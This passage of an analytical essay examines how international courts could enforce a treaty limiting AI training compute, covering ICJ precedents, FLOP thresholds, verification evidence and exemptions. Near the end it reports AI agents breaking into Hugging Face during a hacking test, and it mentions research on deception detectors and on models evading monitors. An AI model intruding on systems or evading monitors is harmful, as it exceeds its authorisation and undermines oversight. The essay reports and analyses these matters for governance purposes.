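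Domestic politics can defeat a government that wants to comply. In 2004 the ICJ held that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans on death row. Officials had not told most of them of their right to help from their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out the judgment, but the US Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's order bound those courts, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, in 2008. Italy's parliament passed a law to carry out a 2012 ICJ judgment protecting Germany from wartime compensation claims, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court refused to give the judgment effect. Germany sued again in April 2022, and Italy created its own compensation fund the next day.

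Reputation matters most to states that depend on others' goodwill. In *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* (2024), Alexianu argued that Israel was more open to pressure than Russia because it relied on Western allies and had defended itself in court. Even an order Israel disobeyed could help domestic critics of those allied governments, for example in a Dutch lawsuit over aircraft parts. His argument about outside pressure is sound, but Garay and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Israel had not complied with any of the Court's three orders on Gaza.

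Outside bodies have been better at getting losing states to comply when they offered help as well as criticism. Nigeria at first rejected a 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon. The UN Secretary-General mediated and set up a joint commission to mark the border and oversee the withdrawal of troops, and Nigeria agreed in 2006 to leave.

Low stakes, a clear order and a co-operative loser tend to occur together, and there have been too few judgments for researchers to say with much confidence which of them leads states to comply.

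### Proposals for stronger enforcement

In 2020 the ICJ decided that three of its judges would monitor compliance with each interim order and recommend further steps to the full Court. A change to its Rules, in force since February 2026, states that the Court can require compliance reports and will normally publish them. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Court published Myanmar's reports before the change took effect. The new rule does not cover final judgments, so it would not have required Japan to explain NEWREP-A.

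Garay and colleagues argue that when a losing state disobeys a judgment, any state may respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing a government's assets, but that international law permits if they are proportionate, reversible and aimed at making the other state comply. Garay and colleagues reason that the Charter forbids states to settle disputes by force, so states need a working court as an alternative. Each act of disobedience damages that court and so injures every state, including those with no interest in the original dispute. On this view, a losing state owes obedience to the whole international community.

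One proposal is for the General Assembly to create an "Outcasting Council" to stop dozens of governments from overreacting separately. It would monitor rulings, judge how serious each failure was and co-ordinate responses, such as diplomatic isolation, economic sanctions or an end to military aid. The council would lift these measures once the state complied. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto its creation, because the Assembly can set up subsidiary organs by vote.

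The Court's Statute says that a judgment binds only the parties. Garay and colleagues argue that this settles who has to obey but not who is entitled to complain, because a state may owe its obligation to other states as well. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on states accepting that uninjured governments may use countermeasures. The International Law Commission left that question open in 2001 and called the practice "embryonic". States have become bolder since, notably by freezing more than $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine.

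The bigger difficulty is that the effect of sanctions depends on who imposes them. A hundred small economies could do little to the United States, whereas a few large ones could ruin a small state over a minor failure. Tougher enforcement would also make consent riskier for states. Even without sanctions, fewer than half of the UN's members accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and several states have withdrawn their consent over a single case. If each judgment carried a real threat of isolation, the states that stayed might comply more often, but there might be fewer states a court could judge.

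The proposal also assumes that disobedience is easy to recognise. Disobedience was obvious in 1986, when the United States kept funding the rebels, and in 2022, when Russian troops stayed in Ukraine. Japan's case was harder because an Outcasting Council would have had to decide whether 333 whales a year was a reasonable sample for the research Japan described. The ICJ had needed a trial and three expert witnesses to answer a similar question about JARPA II, and the council's members would have been governments, many of which had voted against each other on whaling for decades.

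## Proving how large an AI training run was

Breaches of a numerical limit are easier to recognise than breaches of a test of reasonable research, which is one reason to put a number in an AI treaty. No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 limits how anyone trains an AI system. The closest to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024 and concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

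Governments with leading AI industries have made smaller commitments. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026; "SI" means AI) reports that the United States and China had discussed a way of warning each other about serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet operating. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement recorded the agreement, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

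A court would need a treaty text to apply, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with definitions precise enough to litigate. The draft has no official standing, and it sends disputes to an Executive Council rather than a court. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. States that wanted an independent ruling would have to add a compromissory clause, which refers disputes to a court or tribunal.

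### Why the draft counts operations

An AI model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, and each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic. The total number of arithmetic operations in a run is its training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore limits training compute, which developers can estimate in advance.

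A limit on an AI system's abilities would also be harder for judges to apply than a limit on the size of its training run. Chemical weapons inspectors can test a sample for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University), an analysis of past arms control inspections, points out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors enforcing a limit on abilities would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and the parties' experts would disagree. The ICJ's findings in Pulp Mills were firmest where it could compare a measurement with a limit.

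But countries can agree on a numerical limit and still dispute whether one of them exceeded it. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves and reported that they had probably exceeded the cap. Some seismologists replied that it had misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried those waves. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site to improve the estimates.

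### The limits in the draft

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by learning or search. It sets three limits:

- A run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations, is illegal.
- Later training of an existing model, which engineers call post-training, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
- A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve it in writing, and the treaty's technical body can monitor it.

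Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology.

The draft backs these limits with rules about hardware. It measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be at a site that the state has declared and inspectors can enter.

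### Two thousand chips for twenty days

Suppose one state accuses another of exceeding the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and both agree that the accused state used 2,000 H100s for 20 days. The chips can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second in total, so in 20 days (1.728 million seconds) they could have done at most 3.4 × 10²⁴, more than three times the limit.

No large group of chips reaches its peak speed, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. The share of the peak they do reach is called utilisation. At 25% utilisation, the run would have used 0.85 × 10²⁴ operations and complied with the treaty, while at 40% it would have used 1.37 × 10²⁴ and broken it. The run was illegal if utilisation was above about 29%. Scher and colleagues describe 50% as realistic but optimistic, so a judge could not dismiss either 25% or 40% as absurd.

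The court therefore cannot decide this claim from the chip count and needs records of what the chips did. The count can settle some other claims. If the accused state had only 250 H100s, it could not have reached the limit in 20 days, even running them at full speed with 8-bit numbers, the fastest format the chip supports for this work. If the 2,000 chips were in an undeclared building, their presence there was a breach, whatever they were doing.

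The applicant should also claim a breach of the duty to report. At 25% utilisation, the 2,000 chips would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in less than six hours. Over 20 days, 0.3% utilisation would be enough. If the accused state never reported a run, it would be in breach on either side's figure. As in Pulp Mills, the judges could then find a procedural breach without settling the scientific dispute. The accused state's remaining defence would be that the chips were not training anything.

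For the 10²⁴ limit, even good records would give an estimate with a margin of error, so the standard of proof would matter, as it did for the mercury in the river. If the standard error were 3 percentage points, an estimate of 33% utilisation would easily satisfy the balance of probabilities, but a court that wanted to be 99% sure would need an estimate of about 36%.

### Disputes over definitions

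**Number formats.** Computers can store a number in 8, 16 or 32 bits. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed. The draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, so the same chips can exceed the limit at a lower utilisation when they use 8-bit numbers.

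| Utilisation (2,000 H100s, 20 days) | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.85 × 10²⁴ (legal) | 1.71 × 10²⁴ (illegal) |
| 40% | 1.37 × 10²⁴ (illegal) | 2.73 × 10²⁴ (illegal) |
| 100% | 3.42 × 10²⁴ (illegal) | 6.84 × 10²⁴ (illegal) |

A run can also mix formats. At 25% utilisation, the state in the example would exceed the limit if its chips spent more than about 17% of their time on 8-bit work, so the records would have to show which formats the chips used as well as how many hours they ran.

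Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. A common version of this technique adds about a third to the arithmetic. A developer who calculates training compute from the size of the model and its data might get 0.85 × 10²⁴ operations, while a counter on the chips would show 1.14 × 10²⁴. The draft refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which favours the higher figure, but the developer could argue that repeated work adds nothing to the model.

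The size of a training run depends on what counts as one run. Developers restart training after crashes, change the data halfway and train many small versions to choose good settings. Suppose a company spends 10²² operations on each of 100 trial versions, then 0.5 × 10²⁴ on the final model. The draft's definition of a run includes large searches for good settings, so the trials probably form one run of 10²⁴ operations, exactly at the limit. It is less clear whether the final model belongs to the same run. If it does, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴.

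To decide whether two stages belong to the same run, a judge could ask whether the parameters from one carried over into the next. Under that test, a restarted run would count as part of the original run, while separate experiments would not be combined. The test would leave out a search that produced only knowledge of the best settings, which is perhaps why the drafters mentioned searches separately. Counting everything connected with a model as one run could make a year of ordinary research a single illegal run.

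The lower limit of 10²³ for later training exists because many powerful models are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Governments cannot stop people from using models that anyone can download, but they can try to stop large modifications to them. The drafters explain in their commentary that the lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the article covers all later training and gives older models only as an example.

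The difference could decide a case. A company might train a new model with 5 × 10²³ operations and later add 2 × 10²³, for a total of 7 × 10²³. The second stage is illegal under the article but may be allowed under the commentary. Courts interpret treaties mainly from their text, so the article would probably prevail.

Training changes a model's parameters, while using the finished model leaves them unchanged. Engineers call this use inference, a term unrelated to a judge's inferences of fact. Training is harder to distinguish from use in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the parameters, because making the attempts takes the same kind of arithmetic as answering a customer.

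Suppose the attempts took 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations and the adjustments 0.6 × 10²⁴. The run is legal if only the adjustments count. The draft lists reinforcement learning as training, so the attempts probably count too. A developer that trains a model on answers it had already given to customers has a better argument for excluding the operations that produced them, since it would have done them anyway.

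A technical annex could settle most of these questions before any dispute arose, and Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes. If judges had to settle them during a dispute, they would already know which side each counting rule favoured.

### What each kind of evidence would prove

A court would want to know whether the chips were used as their owner declared, and whether there were any undeclared uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into these two questions. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not been peer reviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, covers similar ground.

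| Evidence | What it could prove | Readiness | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | The most the known chips could have done | Usable now | Owners, chip makers, the treaty's technical body |
| Power data and site images | That a large site exists and is busy | Usable now for large sites | Foreign governments, grid companies |
| Logs of chip use | How much computing took place, and for what | Ordinary logs exist; trustworthy ones need research | The accused state or its companies |
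| Re-running part of the work | That the logs are accurate where tested | Needs research and a site both sides trust | The testers, using the owner's code and data |
| Inspectors' reports | What was in a building on a given day | Usable now, with access | The technical body or the inspecting state |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records, instructions | Nearly ready | Individuals |

**Chip registers and sales records.** The draft requires each state to register the location, type and number of its large groups of chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register every 90 days. Judges could check it against the records of the few companies that make and sell AI chips. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Judges can use a register to work out the most computing that the listed chips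 could have done, but not what unlisted chips did, so an applicant that suspects a hidden site needs other evidence.

**Power data and site images.** Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 or more H100s, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. A site with 2,000 chips is closer to the "somewhat useful" level. Its chips alone would draw up to 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory can also use.

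A power meter inside the site could show that the chips were busy, which would defeat a claim that they sat idle. Estimating the number of operations from electricity use is much harder, because chips also use power to move data. Baker and colleagues list an open research problem that a court would need solved to choose between 25% and 40% utilisation: how to estimate the best utilisation a given group of chips can achieve on a given job, and the power they would use at that level. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power readings alone could reveal the type of work if a government was trying to disguise it.

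Some of this evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which may not want to show a court how good their satellites are.

Logs come closest to settling the question in the example because they can record which program each chip ran, for how long and in what number format. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of activity, lets verifiers check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for an illegal run.

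In the example, 2,000 chips working for 20 days provide 960,000 chip-hours. At full speed in 16-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours. To rule out an illegal run completely, an accused state that says it was only serving customers would have to document the other 679,000 chip-hours, or 71% of the total. For 8-bit numbers, the share rises to 85%. Documenting only half would not prove the state guilty, because the chips may have been slow or idle during the unexplained hours.

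The ICJ prefers records made at the time to material prepared for a case, so automatic logs of a training run should carry some weight. But the accused state controls the machines that produce them. Chips could one day keep logs that their owner cannot alter. According to Baker and colleagues, security features built into chips offer the most complete view of what the chips did, but these features still have unsolved technical problems, and a state may not trust a rival's chip makers. Until such chips exist, judges would have to rely on logs they cannot fully trust or, if the state refuses to produce them, on any inference they are willing to draw from the refusal.

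Verifiers can check a developer's training log by re-running part of the work. If the developer saved its model at intervals during training, they can take one saved version, repeat the next stretch of training from the declared code and data, and see whether they reach the next saved version. They need to test only a sample of the stretches. If 5% of the stretches in a log were false and testing a false stretch reliably exposed it, 59 randomly chosen tests would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

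This evidence suits a court because both sides' experts could watch the same test. However, Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", since it would handle code and data that are among a company's most valuable secrets. The same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, so experts would have to agree beforehand how large a mismatch must be to count. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for code and data designed to pass a partial check. A successful test would confirm the declared work, but it would not show whether any chips were missing from the log.

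Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They could count chips, install cameras and check whether the chips are connected for training. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than ordinary use does. Inspectors who were present throughout a run could also testify about how it went, but those who arrived a month later could examine the chips but would not have seen the run.

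Who employs the inspectors affects how much a court can rely on them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases. The researchers argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They also see a hiring problem, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

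Under the draft, the Executive Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspicious site, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. A court could not repair this weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to demand such inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger a visit automatically.

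**Whistleblowers.** A training run on thousands of chips involves engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The draft would offer them asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up without new technology, but say how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

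A court would treat one engineer's account cautiously, as the ICJ treated the former Yugoslav officer's testimony in *Corfu Channel*. Her account is more useful when it can be checked, for example if power use jumped on the dates she gives for a run. She can also explain what a log entry means, or testify that her managers told staff to split one project into several.

Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification as "largely independent", which would make agreement between them persuasive. Judges would need to check that the layers are independent in the case before them. If the same company runs the site, writes the logs and installed the power meters, three matching records may amount to one piece of evidence.

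### When the number stops fitting the danger

Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and probably a less reliable one over time. In 2025 more capable models generally needed larger runs, but developers were also getting more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute of models near the frontier that year, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They expected models trained at the limit to become more capable over time as methods improved.

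There is little evidence from 2026. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that even a cap on compute below what developers commonly use will not pause AI development, because data and algorithms will keep improving. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997.

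The limit could quickly become outdated. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10²⁴ at the start, well above the figure for DeepSeek-V3. To prevent this, the draft would restrict research into more efficient training, but a small research team is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

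The draft does not count methods that improve a model without changing its parameters, such as giving it better instructions. In August 2025, more than a year ago, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through ordinary use.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a run stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit serves its purpose. A court asked only whether a state broke the limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to clear a run of 0.85 × 10²⁴, even if the resulting model was widely seen as dangerous. The climate opinions gave judges more room, because due diligence can become more demanding as the science develops, while a fixed limit stays the same.

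An applicant could turn instead to the draft's first article, which forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. The accused state would argue that the next words, "as described in this Agreement", mean that the numerical limits define those activities. But the article also forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", which supports the applicant. If the judges accepted the broader reading, they would have to decide how capable the model was, which the limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

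Changing the treaty's limits is a better solution than stretching its wording. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Such a change could itself cause a dispute, because the articles do not say whether a lower limit applies to a run already under way. International law normally judges conduct by the rules in force at the time. A state could argue that its run was legal when it began, and its opponent could reply that the state chose to continue after the limit was lowered.

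The limit could also become too strict if researchers found ways to make larger models safe. Finke recommends that the restrictions last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. He notes that a condition anyone can verify tends to be a less accurate measure of the risk. The compute limit has the same problem.

If the parties could not agree on a new number, a dissatisfied state might try to leave the treaty by arguing that circumstances had changed. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. Hungary made a similar argument about its Danube dams, and the ICJ rejected it in 1997, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely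 unforeseen. If a treaty includes a procedure for adjusting its limits as AI progresses, that progress would be even harder to call unforeseen.

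## Judging the purpose of an AI training run, and doing so in time

If a state admits the number of operations but claims an exemption, counting them does not settle the dispute. Suppose a government reports that a laboratory is training a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit Scher and colleagues proposed, and calls the run safety research. Judges would have to decide what the run was for, as they did with Japan's whaling. The laboratory might finish the model before anyone filed a case.

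### Who grants the exemption

Under Article IV of the draft AI agreement, a state cannot exempt itself, whereas the whaling convention let Japan issue its own permits. The agreement's technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe. A carveout can allow a run above the limit of 10²⁴ operations, overseen by the body, or create a presumption of approval for smaller reportable runs. Either the United States or China can veto any carveout.

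Before any training run above 10²² operations, a state must file a report that includes all the code and data, and the inspectors can demand changes before they approve the run. During the run, the body can ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Under this arrangement, most of the argument about purpose happens earlier, in front of people who can read the code. Nobody with the power to refuse Japan's target of 850 minke whales examined it until the ICJ did, more than eight years after the programme began. If an international body grants the permits, judges mainly have to decide whether a permit existed and whether the run kept to its terms. They could often do that from dated documents, as the ICJ did with the Uruguayan pulp mill's construction permits.

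A state could still get approval by misdescribing a run. Suppose it declares a model for reading medical scans, but the records later show that only 2% of the training data was medical. The developer might reply, perhaps correctly, that general training improves a medical model. But if its application had promised a different mixture, the judges could compare the promised data with the data used, without settling that argument. Article VIII also protects applied research only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", so an honest medical purpose would not excuse a model that became much more capable in general.

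A state might also complain that it was unfairly refused permission for a training run. The United States could veto a Brazilian medical run while similar American runs went ahead, and the draft does not require the United States to give reasons. Without reasons, judges would have little to review. The judges in the whaling case could review Japan's permits only because Japan had written a research plan.

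Other governments may refuse to give the United States and China this much control over their research. If they insisted on granting their own exemptions, judges would have to apply something like the whaling test.

### Approved techniques and presumed aims

The drafters avoid the question of purpose where they can. Any run above 10²² operations may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. Judges could fairly easily decide whether a technique was on the list on a given day, though a developer might argue that the listing covered its modified version.

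The list could obstruct honest safety research. A laboratory that invents a training method to make models more truthful would have to get it listed before trying it at scale. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel, unlisted method as evidence that forbidden research had taken place. In the current draft, a carveout seems to lift the limit on operations but not the restriction on techniques.

Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A laboratory that trained a cancer model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and no permit would therefore be presumed to have tried to build such a system.

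Exceeding the limit without permission is already a breach, so an accuser can show that the run was illegal without this presumption. The presumption matters because Article XII lets other states take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, against activities aimed at superintelligence. These actions must be necessary and proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort.

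Article II leaves open whether the accused state may prove that it had a different aim. A court would have good reason to allow this. The ICJ has required more certainty for graver charges since 1949, and this clause bases the treaty's gravest charge on a count that could be an accounting mistake. But the presumption has a practical justification, because evidence of a developer's real aim is usually in its own files. A rebuttable presumption would keep most of that benefit, since the state would still have to explain itself.

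### The whaling test applied to safety research

Suppose a treaty lets each government authorise its own safety research, and one government authorises a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The government wants to learn how quickly a method for detecting deception by AI models loses accuracy as models grow. The laboratory has already trained models with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and the new model would be the fifth in the series.

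The project would pass the first part of the whaling test, as JARPA II did, because it involves scientific research. The second part is whether the design is reasonable for the stated objectives. The International Court of Justice listed seven elements for judging this, and most of them have a counterpart in AI training.

| Element in 2014 | Question about the training run | Does it carry over? |
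|---|---|---|
| Decision to use lethal methods | Why not study an existing model? | Yes |
| Scale of the killing | Why 10²⁵ operations? | Yes, but it leaves out the danger |
| Method of choosing sample sizes | Does the plan explain the number? | Yes |
| Targets compared with catches | Did the run use the planned compute? | Mainly for overshooting |
| Time frame | When does the programme end? | Weakly, for a single run |
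| Scientific output | What did the researchers learn? | Yes, but not if judged by publications |
| Co-operation with related research | Could outsiders test the model? | Partly |

The researchers would plot the detector's accuracy against model size on a logarithmic scale and fit a line. Adding the fifth model would make their estimate of the slope about 1.4 times as precise. If every measurement is equally noisy, training each of the four smaller models a second time would improve the estimate by the same amount. This would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in total, a ninth of what the fifth model needs, and no single model would exceed the limit.

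A government that had never considered this option would be in the same position as Japan, which had not studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

The laboratory would have a good answer if it had thought in time to argue that small models cannot reveal a sudden change that happens only above 10²⁴ operations, and that safety researchers most need to know about detectors that fail suddenly. Judges could not reject that argument by calculation.

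In 2014 the International Court of Justice judged Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, by comparing its design with its objective. The Court could leave danger aside because Australia did not claim that the programme would harm the whale stocks. But the more likely a large AI model is to behave in unexpected ways, the stronger the case both for training it as research and for banning it. The whaling test could therefore approve the most dangerous training runs, so an AI treaty would need a separate test of risk.

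Instead of training a new model, the laboratory could study an existing one. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, half as many as the proposed run would take. The government might reply that models from different developers differ in their data and methods as well as their size, which would confuse the comparison. That is a reasonable argument, and the judges could check whether the government made it before the run or only in court.

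**Planned and actual compute.** Japan's low catches suggested that it had not needed 850 whales. Stopping a training run early is weaker evidence that a laboratory planned more compute than it needed, because it may have stopped when the model started behaving alarmingly, and judges should not penalise that. Exceeding the plan is more telling, because a run that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations when the plan called for 10²⁵ would have gone well beyond what the objective justified.

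The International Court of Justice (2014) found JARPA II's open-ended time frame inconsistent with Annex P, the whaling commission's guidelines for reviewing permits. A training run usually ends within weeks or months, so an end date is weak evidence of its purpose. The laboratory's later use of the model is better evidence. Selling access to the model would not prove that the research was fake, since the whaling convention let Japan sell the meat from whales it killed for research. But by the Court's reasoning, the hope of sales could not justify training a larger model than the research needed.

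JARPA II had produced two peer-reviewed papers in eight years, and the Court counted this against Japan. An AI laboratory may have good reasons not to publish, since a paper on how a model evades its monitors could help someone build such a model. Judges could ask for a confidential report instead. Giving other researchers a copy of the model risks a leak, but the laboratory could let them test it on the laboratory's own machines. Judges should count a refusal to allow even that against the government.

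### Where judges would find experts

Judges can see for themselves that a plan gives no reason for its number. They would need expert help with harder questions, such as whether detectors really fail suddenly, and few people are both qualified and independent. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in publications on six leading models and put the technical staff of top AI companies at about 5,000. They think the group critical to the most advanced work probably numbers in the hundreds. In 2025 David Luan, who headed Amazon's research laboratory for advanced AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop such a model.

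Most experts who could judge the purpose of a training run work for a company that might be involved in the case, or for one of its competitors. In the beef hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body objected to two experts merely because they had helped to write an evaluation that one side was criticising.

The shortage of experts is less severe than it looks, because a court needs people who can judge whether the plan's reasoning is sound, even if they couldn't build the model themselves. It could look for them among the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. A strict treaty would also put many leading researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Some AI researchers could similarly become inspectors or court experts, though the parties would need to check whether those researchers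 still owned shares in their old companies.

The judges should also hear the engineers who chose the number of operations, since the ICJ never heard from JARPA II's designers.

### Whether the UN's scientific panel could help

The climate cases were easier because the ICJ and ITLOS could rely on the IPCC. AI now has a similar body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly adopted its terms of reference in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. According to a list of documents from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the panel issued a preliminary report in June 2026. In September it published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

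The brief covered a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that this happened during a test of hacking skills. A treaty might well exempt such a test as safety work. The panel produced its brief within about two months, while an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years.

For now, the AI panel's reports would carry less weight in court than the IPCC's. The IPCC summarises thousands of published papers, whereas AI companies keep much of the relevant information secret. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some notable models. Governments also do not negotiate the AI panel's findings line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries, so they could more easily dispute the panel's findings in court.

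The panel could still answer general questions, such as how much compute medical models normally need. If it reported that they rarely need more than 10²³ operations, a state that used ten times as much would be expected to explain the difference. But the panel could not tell the judges why a particular laboratory had chosen 10²⁵. For that, the judges would need experts who had seen the laboratory's files. The panel might suggest names, as international organisations do for WTO panels.

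The way judges phrase their questions matters too. Finke considers appointing a council of experts to decide when AI has become safe enough to relax a treaty's limits. He thinks governments might reject its view because they weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently, or are more or less cautious. He suggests instead asking the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a particular technical problem.

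The same approach would suit a court. An expert can tell judges whether 10²⁵ operations were statistically necessary without making policy, but would be making policy by telling them that the run was acceptably safe. The International Court of Justice observed a similar limit in 2014, when it said it was not called upon to "resolve matters of scientific or whaling policy".

### How long each step takes

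A court could rule correctly but too late, because 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Draft agreement: acknowledge another state's concern | 36 hours |
| 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations | About 3 days |
| Draft agreement: clarify the matter | 5 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: respond to a request for clarification | 10 days |
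| ITLOS: interim order on southern bluefin tuna | 28 days from the request |
| ICJ: interim order against Myanmar | 73 days |
| ICJ: judgment in the whaling case | 46 months |
| ICJ: judgment against Myanmar | 7 years |

AI technology could change a great deal during a long case. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. That would be a factor of about 67 in 46 months, and more than 2,000 in seven years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend. If they failed, then by the time a court ordered a state to delete an old model, far smaller computers might be able to reproduce it.

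The drafters chose short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But they set no deadline for the ruling itself, and China or the United States could block it. The ICJ is much slower, though no single party can block its judgment.

The ICJ can also move faster, but speed helps only if the state is willing to obey. In 1999 the court ordered the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, about a day after Germany filed its case. Arizona executed him anyway. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the court issued an interim order in 18 days, and Russia ignored it.

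Final judgments take longer partly because governments ask for more time. In 2023, for example, Myanmar obtained three extra months for its main written response, according to the IIMM. An AI treaty could set short deadlines and give a tribunal clear jurisdiction, which would remove most preliminary objections. But the ICJ's experts in the Congo case needed ten weeks for their report alone. A purpose-built tribunal might rule on a claimed exemption within six months, but not within five days.

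### What a court could still do

Judges could order a state to pause a training run. Developers would lose relatively little work, because they save their models regularly and can resume from the last saved version.

After a run, the urgent risk is that the model will spread. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so its release could count as irreparable harm, which the ICJ requires for an interim order. An order to keep the model on a sealed server would cause the owner some delay and lost sales. ITLOS has often chosen similarly light measures.

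Judges could also order the state to preserve its logs, code and saved models. Such an order would be important because the draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site. The accused state would therefore keep most of the evidence, and it could delete a log in seconds. The Court found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence, but that finding did not restore what was lost. A treaty could protect evidence better by requiring developers to deposit sealed copies of their logs with a neutral body before any dispute began.

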